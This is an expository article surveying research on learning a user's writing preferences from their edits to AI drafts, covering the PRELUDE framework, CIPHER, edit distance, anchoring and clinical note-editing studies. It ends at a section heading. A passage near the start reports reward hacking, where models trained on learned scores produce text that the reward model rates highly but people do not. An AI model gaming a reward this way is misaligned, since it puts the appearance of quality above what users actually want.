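# Learning an Individual User's Writing Preferences from Their Edits

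## The problem: a draft, a revision and an unstated preference

A writing assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that drafts emails, summaries, reports and similar texts on request. People often edit the draft before they use it. They might cut a greeting, turn a paragraph into bullet points or soften a refusal. Researchers who study learning from edits treat these changes as evidence of that person's preferences, and try to use them to produce drafts that the person will need to change less.

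The *context*, written x, is whatever the assistant receives before it drafts, such as the request, the source document and perhaps the user's calendar. The assistant responds with a *draft*, y. The *edit*, y′, is the user's revision of that draft. If the user leaves the draft alone, then y′ = y and the edit is empty. The *latent preference* is what the user wants from the text but has not told the assistant. It usually stays unstated because, as Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, most users have little practice in instructing language models and find it easier to fix a reasonable draft than to keep rewording the request. They may also be unaware of some of their preferences.

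### Why prose has no automatic check

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical score, called a *reward*, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short piece of code can compute the reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives the simplest form of this rule: 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known correct answer, −1 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) required final answers to mathematical problems in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find and check them, and used test cases to judge the model's code. Similarly, a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of inference and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

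Nobody can write the equivalent function for an email, because such a check needs a standard settled before the text exists and a mechanical procedure for applying it. An email about a delay has thousands of acceptable versions and no reference answer, and which version is good depends on who sends it and who reads it. Code can confirm that the email contains the new date and stays under a hundred words, but an email that insults the recipient could pass both checks. *RLMR* (2025), a method for training models on creative writing, uses one language model to turn the constraints in a request into a checklist and verify each item, and a separate, learned score to cover quality and style.

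An experiment in programming suggests how much a mechanical check can help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) generated training problems for a small coding model and ran candidate solutions to decide which problems to keep. When they had a language model judge the solutions instead, the trained model's average over three coding benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 25.0, even though the judge had correct answers to compare with. A judge of prose has no such answers, and this affects a large share of language model use. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use is open-ended generation, including creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanation.

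The usual stand-in is a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict people's judgments and then supplies the score. DeepSeek had already described the division of labor in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024): rules and compilers wherever they apply, and for creative writing a reward model that sees only the question and the answer. The common recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, starts from pairs. People see two texts, y₁ and y₂, for the same context and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model r until the formula

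P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

fits their choices as closely as possible. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives y₁ a 73% chance of winning. The reward model in *RLMR* learned from 200,000 labeled samples of this sort.

A model trained on a learned score can find texts that the reward model rates highly but people do not, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them hacked in large-scale training, and in the last stage of training *DeepSeek-R1* it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Motwani and colleagues saw the same problem in fiction writing. When a language model scored stories against a fixed list of criteria, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the untrained model's did not consistently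 improve.

The human judgments that reward models learn from are also unreliable. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) calls human evaluation of creative writing the gold standard, but also expensive, slow and low in agreement between annotators. Some of that disagreement is presumably carelessness and some is taste, and a reward model that pools everyone's votes cannot separate the two. Its output is a *generic quality reward*, a score for how good many people or experts would judge a text to be. A *personal reward* scores how well a text suits one user. Strangers' votes are mostly the wrong data for that, and the user's own reaction to a draft is the obvious data to use instead.

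### Edits and paired comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for making language models agreeable to their users, gets its data from hired annotators, who read two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, observe that people don't do this task naturally, so annotators often need to be paid and their labels typically need a quality check. In ordinary use, an assistant normally offers one response, as Gao and colleagues note in the slides for their paper, so the user has nothing to compare it with.

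An edit costs the developer almost nothing to collect, because the user makes it anyway. Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality because the user, unlike an annotator, is about to send the email. This argument holds only up to a point, since the user is trying to finish the text rather than teach the assistant. A user who stops revising when the text is good enough leaves a version that is better than the draft but still short of what they would ideally want, a case that Misra and colleagues allow for.

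Edits also provide a different kind of data. In the usual comparison, the model samples both texts independently. They may differ in many ways, and the annotator's choice adds one bit of information about all those differences together. In an edit pair, the model writes one text and a person revises it to produce the other. The two texts often share most of their words, so the pair shows which parts the person objected to and what they wrote instead. Each edit also comes from a particular person, so a company can either pool edits from thousands of users to learn general preferences or personalize by keeping one person's edits separate and learning that person's preferences.

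### The interaction loop and its objective

Gao and colleagues gave the problem the form that later work has mostly kept. Their framework, which they call PRELUDE, runs over T rounds, and in round t five things happen:

1. The user presents a context xₜ.
2. The assistant infers a preference fₜ from xₜ and from the history of all earlier contexts, drafts and edits.
3. The assistant uses fₜ and xₜ to write a draft yₜ.
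4. The user revises the draft to y′ₜ, following a latent preference f*ₜ that the assistant never sees.
5. The assistant incurs a cost cₜ = Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ), which measures how much the user had to change.

The assistant aims to minimize the total, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T. There is no separate test at the end. Every use of the assistant counts toward the total and also provides evidence about the user's preference, so an assistant that learns slowly adds more to the total before it has learned.

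They use *edit distance* for Δ, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edit. Vladimir Levenshtein defined this measure in 1965. A computer finds it by filling in a grid, where cell D(i, j) holds the distance between the first i tokens of the draft and the first j tokens of the edit. D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers: D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a token; D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts one; and D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two current tokens differ, which keeps or substitutes one. The grid starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and its last cell holds the edit distance between the full texts.

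Suppose a draft reads "I am writing to let you know that the report is late," and the user changes it to "The report is late." Counting whole words as tokens and ignoring capitals, the user has deleted eight of twelve words. The distance is 8, the fewest edits possible, because each edit can remove at most one word. Long texts can have very large distances, and one such outlier can dominate a sum, so Gao and colleagues also report a normalized distance, which divides by the length of the longer text and therefore never exceeds 1. In this example it is 8/12, or 0.67.

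Edit distance is a crude measure of effort. The user who cut those eight words removed no facts and needed perhaps two seconds. If the user had changed "the report is late" to "the report is not late," the distance would have been only 1, but the meaning would have reversed. *MindCopilot* (2026) proposes a distance that gives more weight to semantic rewrites and factual corrections than to surface changes. In logs of people revising AI suggestions, this weighted distance tracked editing time better than conventional edit distances did. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) reports that a measure based on text compression reached a correlation of 0.81 with editing time once the calculation included the expert knowledge that the editors had drawn on, while traditional measures captured editing time poorly. On a second dataset, though,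 the compression measure predicted editing time only about as well as Levenshtein distance did. Plain edit distance is probably a tolerable proxy for effort on routine corrections but a bad one for edits that require thought.

### Two assumptions

Gao and colleagues state two assumptions behind the loop. The first is that in each round, a latent preference drives all of the user's edits. This preference may vary with the context, so the same person can want an informal tone for family and a formal one for colleagues. The second is that an assistant that knew this preference would reduce the edits to the minimum possible.

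They do not claim that the minimum is zero, because a model may fail to follow a correct preference and a user may make edits that contradict their own taste. Their experiments support the second assumption if the minimum can be above zero. An *oracle agent*, an assistant that receives the true preference at the start of every round, had a total edit distance of 6,573 tokens over 200 summaries, against 48,269 for an assistant that learned nothing. For emails, the totals were 1,851 and 31,103. Knowing the preference therefore removed 86% of the editing for summaries and 94% for emails, at least when GPT-4 played the user.

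Experiments with that simulated user cannot test the first assumption, because the experimenters built it in. They gave GPT-4 a preference and told it to revise any draft that didn't satisfy that preference. Real people also revise for other reasons, including to correct facts, as Gao and colleagues mention. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which clinicians had revised notes drafted by a commercial AI product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change based on information the model had never received, such as an observation nobody had recorded. Nobody could have predicted those changes from the clinician's preferences. The figure may well be lower for ordinary correspondence, since in medicine the writer often knows much that the assistant does not.

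Misra and colleagues assume less here. They describe the user as an unknown probability distribution q(y′ | x, y) over revisions, given the context and the draft, and define the cost of a draft as the expected edit distance between it and a revision drawn from that distribution. This allows for edits that no stated preference explains, but it also drops the assumption that the edits reflect something a person could read and correct.

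### One edit, four explanations

Even if taste did drive every edit, a single edit would not identify it. Gao and colleagues warn that edits are implicit and open to "diverse interpretations," and the edit to the email about the late report has several. The user may like short sentences, or may not mind long ones but dislike openings that announce what the message is about to do. The recipient may be an old colleague with whom the user never bothers with formalities, or the user may have been in a hurry.

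All four fit the eight deletions perfectly, but they make different predictions about the next message. Suppose the user writes to the same colleague on a quiet afternoon to say that the report will arrive on Thursday because the finance department sent its figures late.

| Explanation of the first edit | The next draft it calls for |
|---|---|
| Likes short sentences | "I am writing about the report. It will arrive on Thursday. Finance sent the figures late." |
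| Dislikes announcing openings | "The report will arrive on Thursday because finance sent the figures late." |
| Knows this recipient well | "Thursday for the report. Finance again." |
| Was in a hurry | "I am writing to let you know that the report will arrive on Thursday because finance sent the figures late." |

How much the assistant can learn from the next round depends on what the user is writing. If the message went to a new client, familiarity would no longer be a reason for brevity, so the third and fourth explanations would both call for a full draft, and the assistant could not tell them apart from the user's reaction. The assistant may also lack context. It might see the recipient's name but have no record of the friendship, and it will rarely know that the user had a train to catch. Haste is not a preference about prose, but an assistant that takes the first assumption literally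 will still infer a preference from the edit and apply it when the user has plenty of time.

### From edits to better drafts

A system can use a person's edits to improve later drafts in two ways. One is to change the prompt and leave the model as it is. CIPHER, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues built for their framework, has a language model describe the user's apparent preferences and adds this *preference description* to later prompts. The user can read the description and correct it. Storing a description for each of a million users also takes few resources, whereas Gao and colleagues argue that retraining a model for each user would be expensive and could invalidate the results of safety tests done before release.

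The other approach changes the model's weights, or a reward that steers the model. Misra and colleagues point out that one edit can be used in several ways: the revision as a target to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), the revision and the draft as a preferred and a rejected text (direct preference optimization), and the edit distance as a penalty to reduce. Nobody has to put the preference into words, which matters if some of what people like about prose is hard to describe. But training requires enough edits, and one person produces them slowly.

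The first of two questions that recur in this report is what an assistant should do when a user's taste conflicts with generic quality. A panel of editors might well find "The report is late" curt and prefer a version with an apology and a new date. A generic quality reward trained on their votes would then push the draft back toward the words this user deletes. It is not obvious, though, that the user's preference should always take priority, since some edits make a text worse for its reader.

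The second is whether anyone can learn one person's taste from a few edits without *overfitting*, which means learning accidental features of those edits that mislead on the person's next text. The rule "delete the first eight words" fits the example exactly but would ruin almost any other email. "Be brief" is a better rule, but with only one edit as evidence, it is still a guess.

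## What an edit reveals about taste and what it hides

The eight deletions in the email about the late report could reflect the user's taste or just a hurry, so it makes sense to treat an edit as an imperfect measure of taste. Edits can hide taste because the draft biases users toward its own wording, and because users run out of patience before they have changed everything they dislike. Edits can also include changes that look like taste but have other causes, such as adding facts that only the user knows, making corrections that almost anyone would make, or adapting the text to the occasion.

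### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the influence of an existing draft on what the user ends up writing. Someone editing a draft only has to decide which words to reject, so they may keep many that they would never have chosen on a blank page. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of beginners revising machine-written audio descriptions, cites earlier research on the risk that editors accept flawed machine text, or modify it lightly, instead of rebuilding it. It also cites evidence that experts edit a draft differently depending on whether they believe an AI wrote it, so the same person's edits to the same words could differ even if their taste hasn't changed.

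Some of the clearest measurements of a suggestion's pull come from outside writing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These radiologists were trained to find a right answer, whereas a person deciding whether "I wanted to reach out" sounds like them has no such standard to check against. The pull may well be as strong in prose, although this experiment did not test that.

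A small calculation shows why anchoring is a problem for a learner. Suppose that style came down to one number, the average length of a sentence. The draft averages 24 words, the user would ideally like 14, and the edit covers only 40% of that distance, so the edited text averages 20. Write s for sentence length, s* for the user's ideal and α for the share of the distance that the edit covers:

s(y′) = s(y) + α (s* − s(y))

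The assistant sees only the 24 and the 20. These numbers fit an ideal of 14 with α = 0.4, but they also fit an ideal of 20 with α = 1, in which case the user got exactly what they wanted. An edit to a second draft with a different starting point would distinguish the two. If the same user lengthened the sentences of a terse draft from 9 words to 11, the two edits together would give α = 0.4 and s* = 14. An assistant that writes every draft in the same style never sees an edit from a different starting point. If it adopts 20 as its target, the next edit starts from 20, which can create a feedback loop. In practice, α surely varies between features of style and between days, so real edits would never give such an exact solution.

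### Limited effort and the unedited draft

Users also differ in how much editing they are willing to do. Many doctors now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In the 960 such notes studied in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, but the averages of individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty accounts for part of this spread, with a median of 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology. Taste seems unlikely to account for all the rest.

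The physicians left 143 of the 960 notes, or 14.9%, unedited. A user may leave a draft unedited because it is just right, because they saw things to improve but did not think them worth the trouble, or because they barely read it. Gao and colleagues' cost function assigns zero to all three cases.

How much an assistant can conclude from an unedited draft depends on the user. Suppose half of all drafts suit a user, who never edits those. If the user edits 90% of the other drafts, an unedited draft has a 91% chance of being suitable. If the user edits only 20% of them, the chance is 56%, barely above the 50% the assistant could have assumed without knowing whether the draft was edited. An unedited draft from the physician who usually changes 69.3% of the words is therefore much stronger evidence that the draft was suitable than one from the physician who changes 1.9%.

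People can also be satisfied with a text that they know does not sound like them. In an essay-writing experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on a language model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than participants who had no model. The two groups were about equally satisfied. An assistant could correctly infer from the heavy users' satisfaction that they were happy to hand in their essays, but it would be wrong to infer that they approved of its style.

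Users are especially unlikely to correct a draft's omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can be good at catching mistakes that are on the page. Omissions may be harder to catch, according to the review, because the editor has to notice that something is missing. In correspondence, for example, a user might always ask after the recipient's family. If a draft lacks the question, nothing on the screen reminds the user to add it, and the assistant may never learn of the habit.

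Edits provide no evidence about text that users don't let the tool draft. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians often either edited heavily or used the tool only for the sections of the note where they trusted it. The second group left no edits for the sections where the drafts suited them least.

### Facts, common corrections and occasions

If a user changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday" because the meeting has moved, the edit doesn't reflect their taste. Neither does correcting a misspelled name or a sentence that breaks off halfway. Almost anyone would make these changes, so they show a fault in the draft but tell us almost nothing about the user.

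The demands of the occasion are harder to separate from taste. Clinicians who faced more scrutiny from billing departments and lawyers reported spending more effort on correcting errors, restoring missing details and rewriting text to fit the norms of their specialty. A doctor who expands every abbreviation for an insurer might happily write in fragments for herself. An assistant can predict her next edit to an insurance note without knowing whether she likes full sentences or merely needs them, so it should learn the pattern either way. But it makes mistakes when it applies that pattern to her other writing. Gao and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the latent preference vary with the context, but the assistant still has to determine which contexts belong together.

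Counting changes does not show which of them reflect the writer's taste. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that studies scoring the similarity of two notes typically give one total for the whole note without showing what content changed. Edit distance has the same defect. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" and changing "cozy" to "comfortable" each count as one substitution, but only the second is likely to reveal anything about the writer.

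### Editing a machine's draft into one's own voice

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how much of a person's style survives in an edit. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They excluded everyone who didn't finish or never edited a draft, which left 81.

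Each participant picked six of eight kinds of personal writing, including wedding vows, apologies, letters of condolence and eulogies, and made up some details for each. Participants wrote two of the six, chosen at random, on their own. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, and participants spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. Two drafts for the same participant were no more alike in style than drafts for different participants, so the researchers found no sign that the model had picked up a person's style from the details they provided.

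To measure style, Baumler and colleagues used an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. The model is trained to place texts by the same author close together even when their subjects differ. The similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers tried six such models on the unassisted texts. Given a text and 81 candidates, the best model ranked the other text by the same author first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, so it clearly detects individual style but also misses a lot.

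The table gives the main comparisons as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The sign reflects only the order of subtraction. The last column repeats each comparison with a different embedding model.

| Finding | g | g, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Editing brought the text closer to the writer's own unassisted writing | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| The edited text was closer to the writer's own unassisted writing than to other participants' | −0.56 | −0.30 |
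| Editing took the text further from machine text | −0.41 | −0.55 |
| The edited text was still closer to machine text than to the writer's own unassisted writing | −1.43 | −2.30 |
| The edited text was closer to other participants' edited texts than to the writer's own unassisted writing | 1.14 | 2.09 |
| Different people's edited texts resembled each other more than their unassisted texts did | 1.42 | 1.03 |

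Participants' edits moved the drafts further toward their own unassisted writing than toward other people's, so they did more than make the text more human in general. But the shift was small. On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest possible importance, editing raised the similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to machine text from about 0.73 to 0.69, so the edited texts were still closer to machine text. A shared subject does not explain this, because the researchers compared each edited text with machine texts for the same kinds of task as the participant's unassisted writing.

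The changes varied from person to person, but the text people left alone was written by the machine and was much the same for everyone. The changes a user makes to a draft are therefore much better evidence of their taste than the whole edited text, which mostly reflects the assistant's own style.

Participants rated their edited texts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01), and clearly better than the original drafts (g = 0.56). These ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose to edit a machine's draft, 20 to write alone, and 3 to use the draft unedited.

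### Which features people changed

Adding contractions was the most consistent change, and the edited texts contained five times as many as the drafts. Participants also removed 23% of the 254 em dashes and every instance of "dive" and "endeavor," each of which appeared fewer than ten times. They hardly touched other words just as typical of machine writing. "Exploring," "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared some 15 to 30 times in the drafts and no more than once in the texts that people wrote alone, but participants removed each only twice.

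Other changes were more personal. One participant replaced "cozy" with "comfortable," and another turned "assistance" into "help." Some switched to British spelling or added religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. One cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man," but others inserted clichés of their own, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives." Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, even though they had supplied the facts themselves. One draft had a Zoom call that should have been a WhatsApp video call.

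Some of the edits that best identified their writers were arguably errors. One participant added two lines with a misspelled word and no space after two of the commas, which raised the text's similarity to their own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the slips, the similarity fell to 0.70. The participant had also left out the space after all six commas in their unassisted texts, so the omission is a habit. But it may not be a preference, since a person might be embarrassed to receive a draft that reproduced it.

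### Does the gap lie in the editing or in the measure?

Baumler and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between what their measure found and what participants felt. One is that edits reflect only part of a person's taste, because people look for a few well-known signs of machine writing, such as em dashes, miss the rest, and tell themselves that the draft is close enough to what they would have written. If so, an assistant that learned from these edits would miss the same signs, and would do better to study texts the user wrote without help.

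The other reading is that people's taste in drafts differs from their writing habits. An embedding captures whatever statistically distinguishes one author from another, and the author may not care about much of it. Someone who writes long, winding sentences can still prefer drafts with short ones. An assistant that imitated this person's old emails would reproduce habits they don't want in a draft, so their edits would be a better guide than their emails.

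Details of the study support each reading. Participants sought out and removed "dive" but left "exploring", which looks like a failure to notice, though they may have seen "exploring" and not minded it. They also added clichés of the kind that critics of machine prose complain about, which suggests that they did not mind such phrases. In an exploratory analysis, editing reduced the similarity to machine text only about half as much on tasks where participants considered personal style less than maximally important, which suggests that motivation, as well as perception, limits what people change. By contrast, the heavy users in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* did notice that their essays had lost their voice. They had relied on the model to help write an essay, whereas Baumler's participants had edited each text specifically to make it sound like them, and that work may have made the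 result feel like their own.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the two readings. Researchers could rewrite the remaining machine-like features of an edited text to match the participant's own writing habits, then ask the participant which of the two unlabeled versions they would send. Choosing the rewritten version would mean that their edits had understated their taste, while choosing the version they had edited would mean that the embedding had been measuring something they did not care about.

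These numbers should be read with caution. Two short unassisted texts are a small sample of anyone's style, and because participants wrote them for different tasks from the ones they edited, the study may underestimate how well the edited texts matched their style. Participants might also have edited more carefully if the apologies and vows had been meant for real recipients. On the other hand, the study excluded people who never edited, whose taste would be the hardest for an assistant to learn.

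If edits understate taste, an assistant can reach the point where its user makes no edits but still sends texts that sound like the machine, and no one could detect this from the edit history.

### Sorting corrections from taste

One edit usually mixes several kinds of change, so a learner must first separate them. Jeong and colleagues, whose clinical corpus supplied the 45% figure for changes based on information the model never had, define an *atomic edit* as the smallest unit of textual change that comes from a single intent, wherever the changed words appear. Switching to British spelling in ten places is one atomic edit, even though edit distance would count at least ten operations. Cutting an opening phrase and correcting a date are two atomic edits, even when both changes are in the same sentence.

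They then classify each atomic edit along three axes:

- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit alters the medical content. It may correct an error, add something missing, remove something inessential, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only format, organization or style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This axis applies to clinical edits. An edit is grounded if the material that the model received supports it. Otherwise it is ungrounded, though it may be perfectly true.
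- **Global or personal.** A global edit is one that most clinicians would make, given the same draft and the same records. A personal edit reflects the preferences of a particular clinician or group, for example for bullet points over prose.

Non-clinical edits are mostly personal, but clinical edits can be personal too. Clinicians may differ in how much detail they include and how firmly they state a diagnosis, although both choices affect the medical content. In ordinary correspondence, whether to give a reason for a delay is likewise a matter of both content and taste.

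The 45% estimate comes from this classification. A language model tagged 57% of the notes, which came from more than 50 specialties, as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then checked a random 20 by hand and judged 80% of them to be true cases, and 0.57 × 0.80 gives 45.6%. With a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. Ungrounded edits are clearly common, but the estimate is too uncertain to report to a decimal place. It also excludes any ungrounded edits the tagger missed.

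Because real clinical edits are private, the researchers built a semi-synthetic dataset to test what such edits do in training. They used 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of patient records. Three small open models drafted a summary of each hospital stay from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft in two steps, first to match the medical content of the summary a clinician had written, and then to match that clinician's style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found every one reasonable. The dataset contains facts that the drafting models could not have known, but little of the haste and anchoring of real editing, because GPT-5.5 was not editing under a clinician's time pressure.

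Supervised fine-tuning on the raw edited summaries made all three models cover more of what a clinician would include, but it also made them less accurate. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a score for the overlap of medical terms with the clinician's own summary rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while a score for factual accuracy against the patient's earlier notes fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. The models had learned from the ungrounded edits to include facts with no source in the notes, so they made some up. A writing assistant trained on its user's corrected dates could likewise start inventing dates.

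To fix this, the researchers undid the ungrounded edits before training and kept the rest. Qwen's overlap score then reached 0.371, almost as high as with the raw edits, and its accuracy recovered to 3.32. When the researchers removed only some of the ungrounded edits, accuracy rose with the share removed, from 2.21 at 30% to 2.40 at 50% and 2.72 at 75%, while the overlap score barely changed. The ungrounded edits had therefore caused most of the invented content and almost none of the improvement in overlap. Nurse practitioners' comparisons of summaries for ten admissions broadly supported this. They judged summaries from the model trained on raw edits less faithful to the notes than the untrained model's in eight admissions, and those from the model trained on grounded edits less faithful in only one.

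A second, stricter filter also removed the personal edits, because Jeong and colleagues wanted a better model for all clinicians, and one doctor's fondness for bullet points is noise for that purpose. An assistant that serves one person should keep the personal edits. It should still discard the ungrounded ones, since a user's private facts will not help with the next text. It can largely leave the global edits, which correct what everybody corrects, to the developers, who can improve the drafts for all users. The same sorting step therefore serves both purposes. In the simulated data, the tagger labeled between 29% and 33% of the edits personal, so the stricter filter discards a large share. Jeong and colleagues mention using these edits to adapt a model to local settings, but leave that to future work.

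The tagger was worst at distinguishing global edits from personal ones. It agreed with the experts on whether a change was clinical for 75% of edits, and on whether it was grounded for 75% to 80%. On global or personal, it agreed on only 13 of 25 edits, or 52%. The sample contained almost equal numbers of each, so guessing would have done about as well. The experts were unanimous on only 64% of the same edits. A company training a general model can tolerate this because it has thousands of edits and loses little by discarding some good ones, but a personal assistant may have only ten to learn from.

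A single edit doesn't show whether most writers would make the same change, so an expert or a language model who sees only that edit has to guess. A service with many users could count how many of them make it. Baumler's participants added contractions so often that the change mainly reflects how stiff the drafts were, even though each participant presumably does like contractions. Few others would replace "cozy" with "comfortable", as one participant did, and if that person made the same substitution in their next letter, it would be fairly good evidence of taste.

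## Turning edits into a written description of taste

Once an assistant has separated a user's taste from corrections and private facts, it has to store what it learned. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) notes that most work on personal writing assistants stores it as a written preference description, such as "brief and informal, with no closing line." The model stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change.

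Gao and colleagues' objections to retraining a model for each user also apply in part to cheaper kinds of training. A developer can leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each user. This costs less, but the adapted model may no longer behave like the one that passed the safety tests. Putting a written description in the prompt carries less of this risk, although prompts can also change a model's behavior. A description also works with models that a developer can reach only through another company's servers.

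### From an edit to a stored description

CIPHER, their algorithm, keeps a history in which every entry pairs a past context with a description. In round t it does the following:

1. An embedding model, in this case one that places texts with similar content close together, computes φ(xₜ) from the context xₜ.
2. CIPHER compares φ(xₜ) with the embeddings of all past contexts by cosine similarity and retrieves the descriptions stored with the k most similar ones.
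3. If k is greater than 1, the language model merges these descriptions into one, fₜ. In the first round the history is empty, and so is fₜ.
4. The language model drafts yₜ from the context and fₜ.
5. The user revises the draft to y′ₜ, and CIPHER computes the edit distance cₜ.
6. If cₜ is no greater than a threshold δ, CIPHER stores fₜ with φ(xₜ) as a confirmed description. If cₜ exceeds δ, the language model infers a new description from the draft and the edit, and CIPHER stores that instead.

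Without the threshold, the model would have to explain edits to drafts that already suit the user. These edits contain almost nothing to explain, so the model would wrongly infer that the user has no preferences.

Suppose the email about the late report is the user's first request and δ is 3. With no history, the assistant writes "I am writing to let you know that the report is late," and the user cuts the first eight words. The distance of 8 exceeds the threshold, so the language model receives both versions and might return "short, direct messages without introductory phrases." CIPHER stores this phrase with the embedding of the request. When the user next asks for a message about the report arriving on Thursday, CIPHER finds the stored phrase and the assistant writes "The report will arrive on Thursday because finance sent the figures late." If the user sends that unchanged, CIPHER stores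 the phrase again.

This works well if the user dislikes introductory phrases. If they were just in a hurry, CIPHER would have stored the same description, because it commits to one explanation for each edit. The second email might not expose the error, because CIPHER counts a draft as confirmation even if the user barely glanced at it. Each confirmation adds another copy of the description to the history, and the merging step favors the most common of the retrieved descriptions, so a guess that was confirmed by chance can outweigh later evidence.

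The prompt that infers a description contains only the draft and the edit, not the user's request or any source document. The model therefore has no reliable way to infer, for example, that the recipient is an old colleague or that a new sentence adds a fact from outside the notes. Retrieval makes up for some of this, because if the request names the colleague, CIPHER may later retrieve the description mainly for messages to that person. But an embedding of the content could just as easily place the message closer to one written to a client about the same report.

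### How much editing the descriptions saved

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER in two experiments, with GPT-4 playing both the assistant and the user. In one, the assistant summarized documents from five sources, and in the other it turned notes from four sources into emails. They ran each experiment three times, with different documents and 200 rounds per run. The simulated user had a separate preference for each source. For example, a summary of a news article had to be a playful story for young children, in short sentences, while a summary of a Wikipedia page had to be brief bullet points. Emails about personal problems had to be informal and short, with no closing. The assistant was not told which source a document came from, so it had to judge from the text which of its stored descriptions applied.

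The strongest competitor for summaries used *in-context learning*. It retrieved the five most similar past contexts, as CIPHER can, but put the old drafts and edits into the prompt instead of a written description of the user's preferences. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens for the best version of each method.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
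| In-context learning | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Oracle agent, given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and 73% for emails. This was 37% and 78% of the oracle's reduction, compared with 23% and less than 1% for in-context learning.

Using descriptions also took fewer tokens, because old drafts and edits make prompts long. For the 200 summaries, in-context learning processed about 800,000 tokens. CIPHER processed about 300,000, twice as many as an assistant that learned nothing. For emails, the best in-context learner used five times as many tokens as the best version of CIPHER.

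Another competing method retrieved five past drafts and their edits, stated the user's preference, and then wrote the new text, all in one call. It scored 40,747 on summaries and 24,292 on emails, so stating the preference evidently helped GPT-4 somewhat on emails. It helped much more when GPT-4 stated the preference right after each edit and saved it. The description also had to suit the kind of document, since methods that kept one description for every kind did worse on summaries than no learning at all.

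On the email task, the version of CIPHER that left the user with the least editing also had the least accurate descriptions of the four versions. Gao and colleagues counted a description as accurate if its wording was closer to the true preference for the current source than to the preference for any other source. By this measure, that version's accuracy was 36.3%, when guessing would have given 25%. The most accurate version reached 48.7% but left the user with 12,634 tokens of editing. The difference in editing could be due to chance, because there were only three runs and the standard deviation for these two versions was about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens. The email preferences also overlap. Two of the four are casual and two are professional, so a description could resemble the wrong one and still lead to a draft that needed few changes.

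CIPHER's retrieval results on emails are also puzzling. Only about 26% of the contexts it retrieved came from the right source, no better than choosing at random among four sources, compared with 66% to 82% on summaries. Yet random retrieval should have made the descriptions accurate only 25% of the time, and every version did better. One of the two measurements is probably misleading. For now, CIPHER's large reduction in editing on emails is good evidence that stored descriptions can help, but weak evidence that they helped by matching the right description to the right kind of email.

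### Why the descriptions came out vague

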